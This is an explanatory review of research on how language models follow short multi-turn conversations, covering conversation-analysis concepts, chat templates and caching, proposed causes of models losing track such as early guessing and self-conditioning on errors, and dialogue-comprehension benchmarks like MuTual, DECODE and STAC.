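# How well language models follow a conversation: the evidence from short multi-turn dialogues

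## What it means to follow a conversation, and how a language model takes part in one

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people mostly use them by sending a message, reading the reply, and sending another message that depends on the first two. Researchers call an exchange multi-turn when the user sends more than one message and later replies depend on earlier ones. Most tests, however, have put the whole task into a single message. This matters because Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that performance fell by 39% on average when models received the same tasks in pieces over several messages, and that it fell even when there were only two messages.

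A turn is one message by one party. But by convention, a "two-turn conversation" has two user messages and a reply to each, for four messages in all.

### What a listener has to track

Ines and Paul are arranging a dinner by text message. Ines asks, "Is the Thai place open on Friday?" Paul answers, "Yes, until ten. I'll book it, but I'll ask you before I pay any deposit." Ines writes, "Good. For six, please." Paul replies, "Six o'clock it is. Did your sister's train get in?" Ines replies, "It did. No, I meant six people, at eight." Paul asks, "Six of us at eight, then. They want forty euros up front. Shall I pay it?"

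Each message here is easy to read, but Paul could not have written his last one from only the message before it. The word "it" stands for a table at the restaurant in his first message, for a train in Ines's last one, and for a deposit at the end. "For six, please" leaves out the verb, the place and the day, all of which Paul has to supply from what came earlier. "Six" could also mean six guests or six o'clock, and Paul wrongly takes it as the hour. He then changes the subject, which puts the dinner aside without cancelling it. In Ines's next message, "It did" answers the question about the train, and "No" rejects the booking for six o'clock. A reader who attached both to the train would think she was contradicting herself. Her correction changes the hour and supplies the number of guests, but the restaurant and the day stay the same. Paul asks before paying because he promised to four messages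 earlier, though neither of them has mentioned the promise since.

Dialogue coherence means that each reply fits what the participants have said, asked, agreed and corrected so far. In *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 paper on human conversation, the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks described adjacency pairs. An adjacency pair is two consecutive utterances by different speakers, in a fixed order, where the type of the first limits what may come second. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Once a speaker has recognisably produced the first part, that speaker should stop and the other should supply a matching second part.

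"It did" counts as an answer because of its position in the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks argue that no feature of sound, grammar, meaning or logic separates an answer from a plain statement, so one has to look at where the utterance comes, for instance after a question. The second part of a pair also lets the first speaker check how the other person understood the first part. "Six o'clock it is" is a proper way to accept a request, and it shows Ines that Paul has misunderstood her. Written messages complicate the pattern a little, since one message can contain several first parts and the person replying has to make clear which response belongs to which.

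In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that saying something does not by itself add it to the conversation. In their example, taken from a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". On the standard account of speech acts, Alan had asked his question as soon as he uttered it. Clark and Brennan hold that he had only presented it, and that the asking was complete only when Barbara showed that she had understood. On their account, every contribution has a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. Through these phases, the two people build common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they take each other to share. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding.

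Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Paul must know that the six people are guests, but not who they are. Listeners give evidence of understanding by acknowledgements such as "uh huh", by visibly paying attention, and by producing a relevant next turn. A typed exchange has no nods or glances, so nearly all the evidence comes from the next turn. Paul shows he has understood by replying "Six of us at eight, then", which adds the number of guests to the common ground.

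A repair came between the misreading and that message. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), chose the word "repair" over "correction" because people also search for a forgotten name, or reword a sentence that contained no audible mistake. They call the item that needs attention the trouble source, and they distinguish the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. A listener who starts one nearly always does so in the very next turn, with "huh?", "who?" or "you mean" followed by a guess. The original speaker can start one within the same turn, just after it, or in their next turn, once the reply has shown that something went wrong. Ines used the last of these. Paul could have started the repair earlier by asking whether she meant six people.

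In recorded speech, speakers start most repairs of their own words in the same turn as the problem, and the vast majority of these succeed within that turn. Few of these repairs reach a chatbot, because users can delete and retype before they send a message. The repairs that remain are mainly clarifying questions, which the chatbot would have to ask, and corrections that users send after reading a wrong reply. Such a correction takes a second user message, so a two-turn conversation is the shortest in which a user can correct a model's misreading.

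Suppose Paul had ended differently. "Booked, six people at eight at the Italian place" fits the message he has just received but ignores the restaurant they had settled on. "Booked at the Thai place, six people at eight, and I've paid the deposit" gets every detail of the booking right but breaks his own promise. "Booked for six o'clock" agrees with what he wrote two messages before but disregards Ines's correction. So a reply can fit the last message, fit the whole conversation or be consistent with the speaker's own earlier statements without doing all three, and a test that scores only the first would pass the reply about the Italian place. Nor should a speaker always stay consistent. Once Ines has shown that "six o'clock" rested on a misunderstanding, Paul should abandon it.

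### How a chat model takes its turn

A chat model in Paul's place would take part in the conversation by continuing a sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model takes in and produces. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains that chat models work this way, like other language models of their kind. Before each reply, software gathers the messages into a list and labels each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for any standing instructions. A template then turns the list into one long sequence, with special markers that show where a message begins or ends and whose it is.

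Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. For many models, the software also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The model then produces its reply token by token. When the user writes again, the software adds the reply and the new message to the list, and the model starts over with the longer sequence.

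Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, put this in symbols. Write q₁, q₂, q₃ for the user's messages and r₁, r₂, r₃ for the model's replies. The history before the third reply is

h₃ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, q₃),

and the model draws r₃ from a probability distribution conditional on h₃, together with any extra material, such as retrieved documents or stored notes, that the system supplies. The model's earlier replies, r₁ and r₂, sit in the history alongside the user's messages. If the model wrote "Six o'clock it is" as r₂, then that sentence is still in its input when it writes r₃, followed by a correction but not erased by it. The promise about the deposit, likewise, exists as some words in r₁. It binds the model only so far as the model, going through the transcript again, gives those words their due.

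OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless", and that they can continue a conversation by adding earlier replies to the next request. OpenAI can also store the conversation, but it still bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain as input. Anthropic also has developers send the full history each time by default. Its *Messages examples* notes that earlier assistant messages do not have to come from the model, so a developer or experimenter can write them.

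Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, but that reasoning is not always included in their input on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company's newer models keep earlier reasoning in the input by default, while certain older ones lose it when the user sends an ordinary new message. The input to those older models then contains their past replies but not the reasoning that led to them.

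In practice, systems avoid repeating all the computation at every turn. To predict a token, a model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, for the tokens before it. Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* explains that a cache stores these so that the model can reuse them. Anthropic extends this reuse across messages. When the third user message arrives, the system can fetch its stored work on everything through the second user message and process only the latest reply and the new message.

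The cache holds intermediate results of processing a particular text. It contains no separate list of what the parties agreed, although it can look like memory. Anthropic's entries expire by default after five minutes without use, and any change to the earlier text makes the stored results from that point on unusable. In either case, the system processes the text again. A user who comes back after lunch gets a reply to the same transcript, but it costs more and may take longer.

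### Requests that leave things out

"For six, please" is an underspecified request, meaning it omits details needed to fulfil it correctly. Clark and Brennan's account suggests that the sender is not to blame, because people try to minimise the work that both parties do together, and it often takes less joint work to offer an imperfect utterance and let the partner help than to compose a flawless one. Sometimes the speaker does not know enough to compose a flawless one. The strategy is sensible as long as the partner helps, by asking or by accepting corrections gracefully.

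Users treat chatbots the same way. Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Alignment*, observe that people find it hard to give a complete and precise instruction at once, so they refine it over several messages. The model failures they list include linking a message to the wrong earlier content, missing what an elliptical phrase implies, and settling on a default reading without asking, which was Paul's mistake.

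Not every conversation of many messages makes this demand. Laban and colleagues call a conversation episodic when its turns may relate to one another but amount to subtasks that one could grade separately. They tried such a case with a German document of ten sentences, which they gave to two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two sentences at a time for translation into English. On BLEU, a score of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o got 35.9 with the whole document at once and 40.9 with the pieces; GPT-4o-mini got 41.7 and 42.1. Neither lost anything, presumably because each new pair of sentences left the translation of the earlier ones as it was. (BLEU is a poor measure of whether a document hangs together, so the result says little about that.)

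Laban and colleagues also used a word problem in which Jay is preparing for a snowball fight and wants to know how long he needs to make 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, so the answer is three hours. A later message adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes. That is 8 an hour, which leaves a net gain of 12, so the answer becomes five hours. To get this right, a model has to combine the new fact with everything before it and replace the old answer rather than add to it, even though that answer was reasonable at the time.

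Laban and colleagues contend that most earlier multi-turn tests were episodic and that such tests overestimate how well models handle conversation. The translation result supports the second claim only modestly, since it covers two models and one task. But the reasoning is sound enough, because a model can do well on a long series of separable subtasks while rarely having to revise anything.

### Turns and tokens

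The length of a conversation can mean its number of turns or its number of tokens, and the two are only loosely related. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, and OpenAI counts the input, the reply and any reasoning towards it. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The six messages between Ines and Paul are about a hundred tokens, less than a thousandth of that. Six hundred messages of similar length would still fill less than a tenth of the window.

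A single message, however, can be very long. One of the six tasks in Laban and colleagues' main experiment asks for a summary of around twenty documents and runs to tens of thousands of tokens, even when the user sends everything at once. Models are known to struggle with long inputs, so length might explain a failure on that task. None of the other five tasks tests long inputs, and length does not explain a failure on the snowball problem.

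Li and colleagues note that when a history outgrows the context window, the system may have to cut it, summarise it, or fetch parts of it from an external store, and a promise made early in the conversation can then disappear from the model's input. A conversation of a few short messages fits in the window, so the model has every earlier word in its input when it writes its last reply.

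## Proposed explanations for why models lose track

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models lose track of a short conversation even when every earlier word is in their input, which rules out simple forgetting. Training may reward a good next reply rather than a good conversation. Models may build on their own earlier mistakes. Users may not make their meaning clear. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, may be poor at tracking things that change. All four could be true at once, but they predict different observations, and some are more plausible than others for conversations of two or three turns.

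### Training for the next reply

Developers commonly finish a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge replies and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Usually they judge one reply to a given history. But a conversation also has a value as a whole, which Li and colleagues write as

J = E[u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T],

where u_t is the value of turn t (a correct answer, say, or a satisfied user) and E averages over the conversations that the model's own behaviour brings about. A clarifying question may add little to u₁ and still raise the total, because it changes what the user writes next. Training that scores only the current reply gives no credit for that.

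If this explanation is right, models should answer before they have the facts, conversations in which they wait should go better, and training on whole conversations should make them wait more often. Laban and colleagues have suggestive evidence about waiting, from conversations in which a simulated user reveals at most one piece of the task per message. In four of the six tasks, models mostly attempted a full answer in their first reply. In the other two, programming and arithmetic word problems, the timing varied more. Conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the first full attempt came in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Early attempts scored lower even though they left room for more attempts, and a conversation ended in success as soon as any attempt was correct. This correlation doesn't establish that waiting helps, because some problems may both invite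 an early guess and be harder to finish.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that guessing at once is a rational strategy, even though it is an error in those conversations, where the first message gives only the user's general aim. They argue that developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so it makes sense for a model to assume what a typical user would want and give a provisional answer. They add that users generally expect an immediate reply rather than a string of questions. In ordinary use, a message often does contain enough information for an answer. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify messages from real multi-turn conversations and found that 36.4% were largely self-contained. Laban and colleagues also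 did not tell the models that more pieces were coming.

Both descriptions can be right. Guessing is sensible if the guess is usually right or the user can easily correct it. Correcting it isn't easy if the model keeps relying on its guess after the user has supplied the facts.

### Mistakes that stay in the transcript

A model's wrong guess stays in its input on every later turn. The simplest explanation for how this harms performance is that errors accumulate at a steady rate. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. From this, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive that a model can complete about ln s / ln p steps with probability s. With p = 0.99, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps and a 97% chance of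 completing three. Steady compounding can therefore make a long task likely to fail but have little effect on a short conversation.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's error rate can rise when its earlier replies contain errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named words turn by turn, and asked for the running total. The more wrong totals they planted among a model's earlier replies, the lower its accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were still prone to this, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply were not. The suggested cause is ordinary next-word prediction, since another error is a likely continuation of a transcript full of errors.

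A single mistake in the context can be enough to make a model less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%, though on 13 problems from the following year it fell from 87.5% to 81.7%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not generally remove the effect.

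Cheng and colleagues also looked at what the models took from the wrong solutions. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. When the prompt included a wrong solution, the models' new solutions were closer to it than the ones they produced without it. A model can therefore try to replace an answer and still reuse its structure. Many of the wrong solutions came from other models, so the effect does not require the model to have made the mistake itself.

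*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a cruder kind of copying on multiple-choice science questions. After seeing wrong answers, seven open-weight models repeated one of them in more than 75% of their own wrong choices. If a model had seen one wrong answer to a four-option question, picking at random among the wrong options would repeat that answer a third of the time. This baseline would be higher if the model had seen several different wrong answers. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

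In conversation, remnants of earlier answers can be harder to notice. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to a similar method. The model switched methods but kept a distance measure from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Laban and colleagues found that even the correct programs from their piecemeal conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single full instruction (850 characters against 668). They attribute the extra length to assumptions that the models never dropped.

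If this explanation is right, later errors should resemble earlier ones, and correcting or removing the model's old replies should help even if the user's messages don't change. The explanation doesn't account for the first mistakes, but early guessing does, so the two explanations complement each other.

### Messages whose meaning is unclear

Liu and colleagues put the trouble elsewhere, in the gap between what users mean and what they write. Let I be the user's intent, C the conversation up to and including the latest message, and R a reply. They write

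P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C).

The sum runs over every intent the user might have. P(I | C) is the probability that the model assigns to intent I after reading conversation C, and P(R | I) is the probability that it would produce reply R given that intent. The paper calls the first term "inference" and the second "execution".

Liu and colleagues argue that models fail in multi-turn conversation because they misjudge which task the user has set, though they keep the ability to do it. In the dinner conversation, for example, "For six, please" could mean six o'clock or six guests. A model might give these readings probabilities of 70% and 30%, and make the right booking 95% of the time when it has the right reading. If Ines means guests, and the other reading never leads to the right booking, the model would succeed 28.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.95). Perfect execution would raise that only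 to 30%.

The paper then argues that a better model would not solve the problem, because different wishes can produce the same short message. The uncertainty about the user's intent (I) that remains after reading the conversation (C) is the conditional entropy H(I | C). If the user has left out a necessary detail, no amount of computation can recover it from C. A model then falls back on what an average user would want. Scaling it up makes its picture of the average user more accurate, but this doesn't help a user who wants something unusual, and may make the model more confident in the wrong reading.

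As support, they observe that models of very different ability suffer a similar relative loss in Laban and colleagues' experiment. They put this loss at about 60%, but that is roughly the share of the single-message score that models kept. The share kept was indeed similar across models, ranging from about 50% to 66%. But this similarity does not show that missing information is the cause, because models trained by similar methods could equally well have a common habit of answering too soon.

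The more serious difficulty with blaming missing information is that the model had the information by the end of the conversation. Laban and colleagues required the shards together to preserve everything needed for the task, and a conversation stopped only when the model had answered correctly or the simulated user had nothing left to reveal. A manual check found about 98% of the simulated conversations valid. When all the pieces came in one message, models did nearly as well as on the original instruction. The replies in between cannot have destroyed the information either, since conditioning on more text never raises entropy on average. A user who asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" has left out facts that no model could supply, which explains a wrong first answer but not a wrong answer after the user has supplied those facts.

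Liu and colleagues partly concede this. They write that in the piecemeal setting the model "usually has access to the raw information" but fails to see how the user means to apply it. Their remedy, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one clear request, works from the same transcript and some general rules, so any task detail it recovers must already be in the transcript. That leaves a weaker claim about scaling. A larger or better-trained model might well learn to use details already in its input, though it could not recover details the user never gave.

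The formula also assumes that once the intent is known, the rest of the conversation makes no difference to the reply. This lets Liu and colleagues write the first factor as P(R | I) instead of P(R | I, C). The evidence on copied mistakes contradicts this assumption by showing that execution also depends on the transcript. Cheng and colleagues' problems were fully stated, so there was hardly any doubt about what the user wanted, but one bad solution in the prompt still lowered accuracy.

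The remaining explanation is uncertainty about what the user means a message to do. Suppose a model has answered the question about Jay by assuming that he makes 25 snowballs an hour, needs 50, and stops half an hour for lunch. The user writes, "He can make 20 snowballs per hour." This replaces the rate but leaves open whether the user has accepted the other assumptions. In Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, a relevant next message is itself evidence of acceptance. A later shard will say that Jay wants 60 snowballs, but no shard will mention lunch, so the user never contradicts the invented lunch break.

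Liu and colleagues say that models often take such a fragment as confirmation when the user means it as a correction. As an example of a rule for their rewriting model, they suggest assuming that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is dissatisfied with it. That rule suits a simulated user who reveals facts and never objects, but it would wrongly count Ines as dissatisfied, because she simply carries on when she is happy with an answer.

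A list in a single message removes most of this doubt, because there is no earlier answer for the user to accept or reject. Laban and colleagues' version also includes an instruction to take every point into account. The remaining explanation therefore predicts the difference between the two formats. It also predicts that "No, I meant six people" will work better than "six people" alone, and that restating the whole request will help even though it adds no new facts.

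### Limits on tracking a changing state

The remaining explanation concerns the models' architecture. In a state-tracking problem, the reader has to work out the final state from a series of changes described in a text. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of five people who each have a coin and trade coins in pairs. Working out who ends up with Carl's coin requires applying the trades in order. Mathematically, each change is an element of a set with a rule for combining two changes into one, and the final state comes from the product m₀ · m₁ · … · m_k.

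Some of these problems are easy to do in parallel. If a light starts off, it is on after an odd number of presses of its switch, so counting the presses is enough. Arbitrary swaps among five objects are harder, because their order matters in a way that allows no such shortcut. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the words at once. This places it in TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that circuits can solve without becoming deeper as the input grows. Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. If the two classes differ, which is widely conjectured but unproved, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length.

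A model that cannot solve such problems at every length can still solve them for short inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to process n symbols in any problem of this finite-state kind (the brackets mean rounding up). By the paper's figures, a 32-layer model can handle 107 symbols and an 80-layer model about 440,000. Applying the rounding strictly gives 64 and 262,144, but the difference hardly matters for a chat of six messages. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) shows that following entities through n changes takes at least log₂(n + 1) layers, so three changes to a dinner booking would need two.

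These results concern what a model could do with the right weights, which training might not find. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained small transformers on a version of the five-object problem. The number of layers d needed for sequences of length n followed d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 fairly closely. By that formula, six layers handle about 23 steps and 24 layers about 310. The models were trained on 100 million examples of this problem alone, so the figures do not carry over to chat, but they make too few layers an unlikely explanation for losing track in a three-turn conversation.

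Experiments with general-purpose models suggest the same thing. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, while models of the previous generation started well but often failed after a certain number of steps. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether models could tell what was in a box after several operations, and found Llama-3.1-70B much more reliable than CodeLlama-13B. Many of the smaller model's errors came from failing to answer "nothing" when the box was empty, which may not be a failure to follow the changes.

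*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) makes the best case that a model's depth could matter even in a short exchange. Information in a transformer moves from shallow layers to deep ones. If the model settles a question only in a deep layer while processing one word, the shallow layers cannot use the result when they process the next. In the paper's example, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then told the user that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there, without acknowledging the switch. Earlier work had found that a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, reached the river reading only in its deeper layers.

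Here the number of changes does not matter, so the calculation about layers does not rule out the problem. Mozer and colleagues say, however, that newer and more powerful models make this error much less often. Another of their examples fits the theory poorly. Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 as a secret number in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, although the reasoning was still in its input. Looking up a number already in the input needs no chain of updates, and Mozer and colleagues themselves describe transformers as highly effective at retrieving earlier words.

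A shortage of depth should also hurt when all the facts arrive in one message, since the model still has to combine them, and it should hurt less when a model can write out intermediate conclusions and read them back. But models did well when given the facts as a list in one message, and the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much in the piecemeal conversations as the others. The second result is also a problem for self-conditioning, if one expects the remedy that worked for running totals to work everywhere. State tracking can explain the difference between the formats only if the model's own replies add to what it must track, such as which proposals still stand and which the user has overruled. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) does count inferring common ground among the tasks that require state tracking.

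Models may lose track of longer conversations for different reasons. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in a 100-turn state-tracking test, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when models kept the full history, but held up when they had a verified summary of the current state. The paper leaves open how much history length, the amount of state and accumulated errors each contributed. A three-turn conversation has a short history and little to track, so errors from earlier replies are the most likely of the three causes there. This fits the paper's finding that keeping a model's own replies in the history lowered success on short tasks.

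## Tests that ask questions about finished dialogues

A simple way to test whether a model can follow a conversation is to show it one between other people and ask questions about it. Every turn is fixed in advance, so the model cannot make an early guess and then build on it. A model that still misreads the dialogue has a problem with comprehension, but if it reads other people's dialogues well and loses track only in its own, the cause must be something about taking part. These tests are also easy to mark because each item has a known answer. However, a model can often find that answer without following the conversation.

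### Choosing the next reply

*MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,860 questions adapted from English listening exams for Chinese high-school students. The model reads a conversation of about five turns and picks the best continuation from four. In one item, a man hands a woman the phone she left behind, and she tells him how much her family enjoyed the meal at "your restaurant". The right reply thanks her for the compliment. One wrong reply apologises for her bad evening, and the other two treat her as a relative or a wife. To reject those two, a reader has to work out that the man is staff and the woman is a customer, though neither says so.

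Human experts scored 93.8%. The best model at the time, a version of RoBERTa (a 2019 language model) trained on most of the questions, scored 71.3%. One version failed an item that required subtracting six hours from five in the afternoon. Any current chat model should be able to do that, so the 71.3% is only of historical interest. The checks that Cui and colleagues ran for shortcuts are more relevant today.

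The simplest shortcut is word overlap. A program that picks whichever reply shares the most distinctive words with the conversation got 55% on an older test made from technical-support chats. On MuTual it got 27.9%, where guessing would get 25%, because the question writers had also put words from the conversation into the wrong replies.

They had less success removing artefacts from the answer choices. When the researchers deleted the conversation and left only the four candidate replies, two versions of RoBERTa still chose correctly 43.7% and 47.7% of the time. Every wrong reply was supposed to make sense on its own, but after thousands of examples the models had evidently learned what a right one tends to look like. Cui and colleagues rightly take the drop in accuracy as a sign that the conversation matters, but the result also means that a trained model can score about 45% without reading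 the dialogue.

A harder version of the test replaces one of the four candidates with a stock line such as "Could you repeat that?" The stock line is the right answer only if it replaced the original right answer. A RoBERTa model that compared all four candidates at once scored 64.3% on this version after training on such questions, but 40.2% after training only on the original ones. For a RoBERTa model that scored each candidate separately, the same difference in training lowered the score by only 6.8 points. So part of what looks like understanding is familiarity with the format, and the size of that part depends on the model's design.

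Leaked test data is a more serious worry for current models. The exam conversations came from public websites that also carried the original questions and answers. Training data drawn from much of the web may include this material, though not necessarily the rewritten replies. A near-perfect MuTual score today would be hard to interpret without a score on new items for comparison.

### Shuffling the turns

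RoBERTa's score on MuTual fell by only 3.8% when the researchers shuffled the order of the messages. The best-known experiments of this kind came a year earlier. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, trained small dialogue models on intact conversations. Then, at test time, they shuffled, reversed or removed earlier messages and measured how well the models predicted the real next reply. Their measure was perplexity,

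PPL = exp(−(1/m) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x)),

where x is the history and y₁ to y_m are the words of the reply. A perplexity of 29 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 29 words. If scrambling the history hardly raises it, the model was getting little from whatever the scrambling destroyed.

On a set of everyday conversations, the transformer's perplexity was 28.7. Shuffling the earlier messages added 0.8, and shuffling the words inside every message added only 0.15. Keeping only the last message added 3.3. The older recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, were usually more sensitive to changes in message order, though still only modestly on most of the data. Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models were far from using all the information available to them.

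One set of results complicates that conclusion. On artificial restaurant bookings, shuffling raised a recurrent network's perplexity from 1.3 to about 45 and the transformer's from 1.07 to 1.45. The transformer's smaller rise still reflects a clear effect of shuffling, since the probability it gave the correct next word fell from about 93% to about 69%. The recurrent network's larger rise doesn't prove that it understood the dialogues, because a model that has only seen bookings proceed in one fixed order may fail on anything unfamiliar.

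If shuffling the earlier messages barely changes a model's predictions, those predictions did not depend much on order, but the test does not show whether they should have. In a game where two players compare lists of friends to find the one they share, removing all but the last message nearly tripled the transformer's perplexity, from 10.6 to 30.7, while shuffling added only about 1. The model needed the earlier messages, but their order may not have mattered, because a list of friends' attributes gives the same information in any order. A reader can also often work out the original order from the messages themselves, since "Yes, until ten" plainly answers a question about opening hours. Averaging over all the words of all the replies can also hide a large effect on the few replies that depend on a correction.

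Later work supports this reading. In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020), models trained on shuffled dialogues scored at most 2% lower on average than models trained on intact ones. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) applied the same idea to a more recent model and found that most of the damage from shuffling was in the fifth of dialogues whose later turns relied most on earlier ones. A good test of order would therefore use conversations in which a different order changes the right answer, such as "Book the Thai place" followed by "no, the Italian one".

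A test can also ask the model to put shuffled turns back in order. Given the messages between Ines and Paul, the model should place "Is the Thai place open on Friday?" before "Yes, until ten". These tests are hard to mark because some turns fit naturally in more than one place. Paul could have asked about the sister's train at several points, and a model that moved his question would lose marks even if the conversation still read naturally. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one accepted order but are not conversations.

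*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025), a collection of tests of how sentences and messages fit together, includes a test of putting shuffled sentences from stories and abstracts back in order. DeepSeek-R1 restored 77% of five-sentence stories perfectly, compared with 89% for the best system trained for the task. Some of its answers that were marked wrong may be reasonable. In one story, Tom lends a friend his phone, the friend keeps draining the battery, Tom gets the phone back much later, and then the phone dies. The story makes equal sense if the phone dies before Tom gets it back, but the answer key has only one order.

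### Spotting a contradiction

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) created a test called DECODE in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. They asked people to continue existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also collected contradictions from real chats with bots. In one, a bot says it is a stay-at-home mom, but when the user asks how many kids it has, it says it has none yet. The model has to decide whether the last message contradicts an earlier one. Half of the last messages do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

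A version of RoBERTa that read the whole dialogue as one text scored about 97%. The researchers then took the contradictory dialogues and deleted the earlier messages that the final message contradicted. The right answer was now "no contradiction", but the model gave it only 34.4% of the time. In the other cases it still reported a contradiction, so it must have been responding to other signs, perhaps to the way people write when told to contradict themselves.

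A second version compared the last message with each of the speaker's earlier messages separately. It did slightly worse on the main test, at 93%, but better after the deletions, at 78.4%. On the chats with bots, it scored 85%, against 70% for the version that read everything together. However, it ignores the other speaker's messages, which can be needed to understand a reply. If Paul answers "yes" to a question from Ines, his meaning depends on what she asked.

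Even the better detector did poorly when contradictions were as rare as they are in ordinary chat. Of 8,933 messages from conversations with bots, 381 were contradictions. The detector caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were actually contradictions.

More recent results concern a related task, noticing when a chatbot's message derails a conversation. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was right 80% to 84% of the time on an English test of this task, depending on the prompt, compared with 77.9% for the best earlier system. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its scores leave room for improvement.

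A yes-or-no question about contradiction also cannot distinguish a mistake from a proper correction, such as Paul's switch from six o'clock to eight. Some later datasets include more than yes-or-no answers. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes one, CIDER, that supplies an explanation for each inconsistent reply and a clarifying message that would repair it.

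### Who is answering whom

When two people talk, each message usually responds to the one before it, but this pattern soon breaks down with more speakers. In one exchange from STAC, a collection of chats from an online board game, a player asks whether anyone has clay and adds that he has wheat and wood to trade. Three others reply "no sorry", "not any more" and "nope, no clay", and he answers "oh well". The model has to identify the links between messages and label each one. Here, the three refusals all answer the question about clay, and "oh well" acknowledges all three. Molweni uses technical-support chats for the same task, and MSDC, a newer collection, uses dialogues between two players building things in the game Minecraft.

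Li and Carenini gave models the messages one at a time and asked how each new one related to what came before. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's links that are correct with the share of the correct links that it found. The comparison is with the best existing parsers trained on examples from the same collections.

| Collection and task | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best trained parser |
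|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, links only | 66.0 | 66.3 | 77.5 |
| STAC, links and labels | 38.8 | 38.7 | 60.7 |
| Molweni, links only | 58.4 | 56.7 | 83.4 |
| Molweni, links and labels | 30.2 | 22.3 | 60.0 |
| MSDC, links only | 66.4 | 69.6 | 88.3 |
| MSDC, links and labels | 31.9 | 34.2 | 79.5 |

Newer and larger models may do better than these two, but the gap probably doesn't measure comprehension alone. On STAC, a parser based on RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, scored 57.0 on links and labels. It is unlikely to follow conversations better than GPT-5-mini in general, but it had learned the annotators' conventions, such as where "explanation" stops and "elaboration" starts. People find these conventions hard too. STAC's annotators reached 0.72 on links but only 0.58 on labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. There are no human F1 scores to compare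 with the models'.

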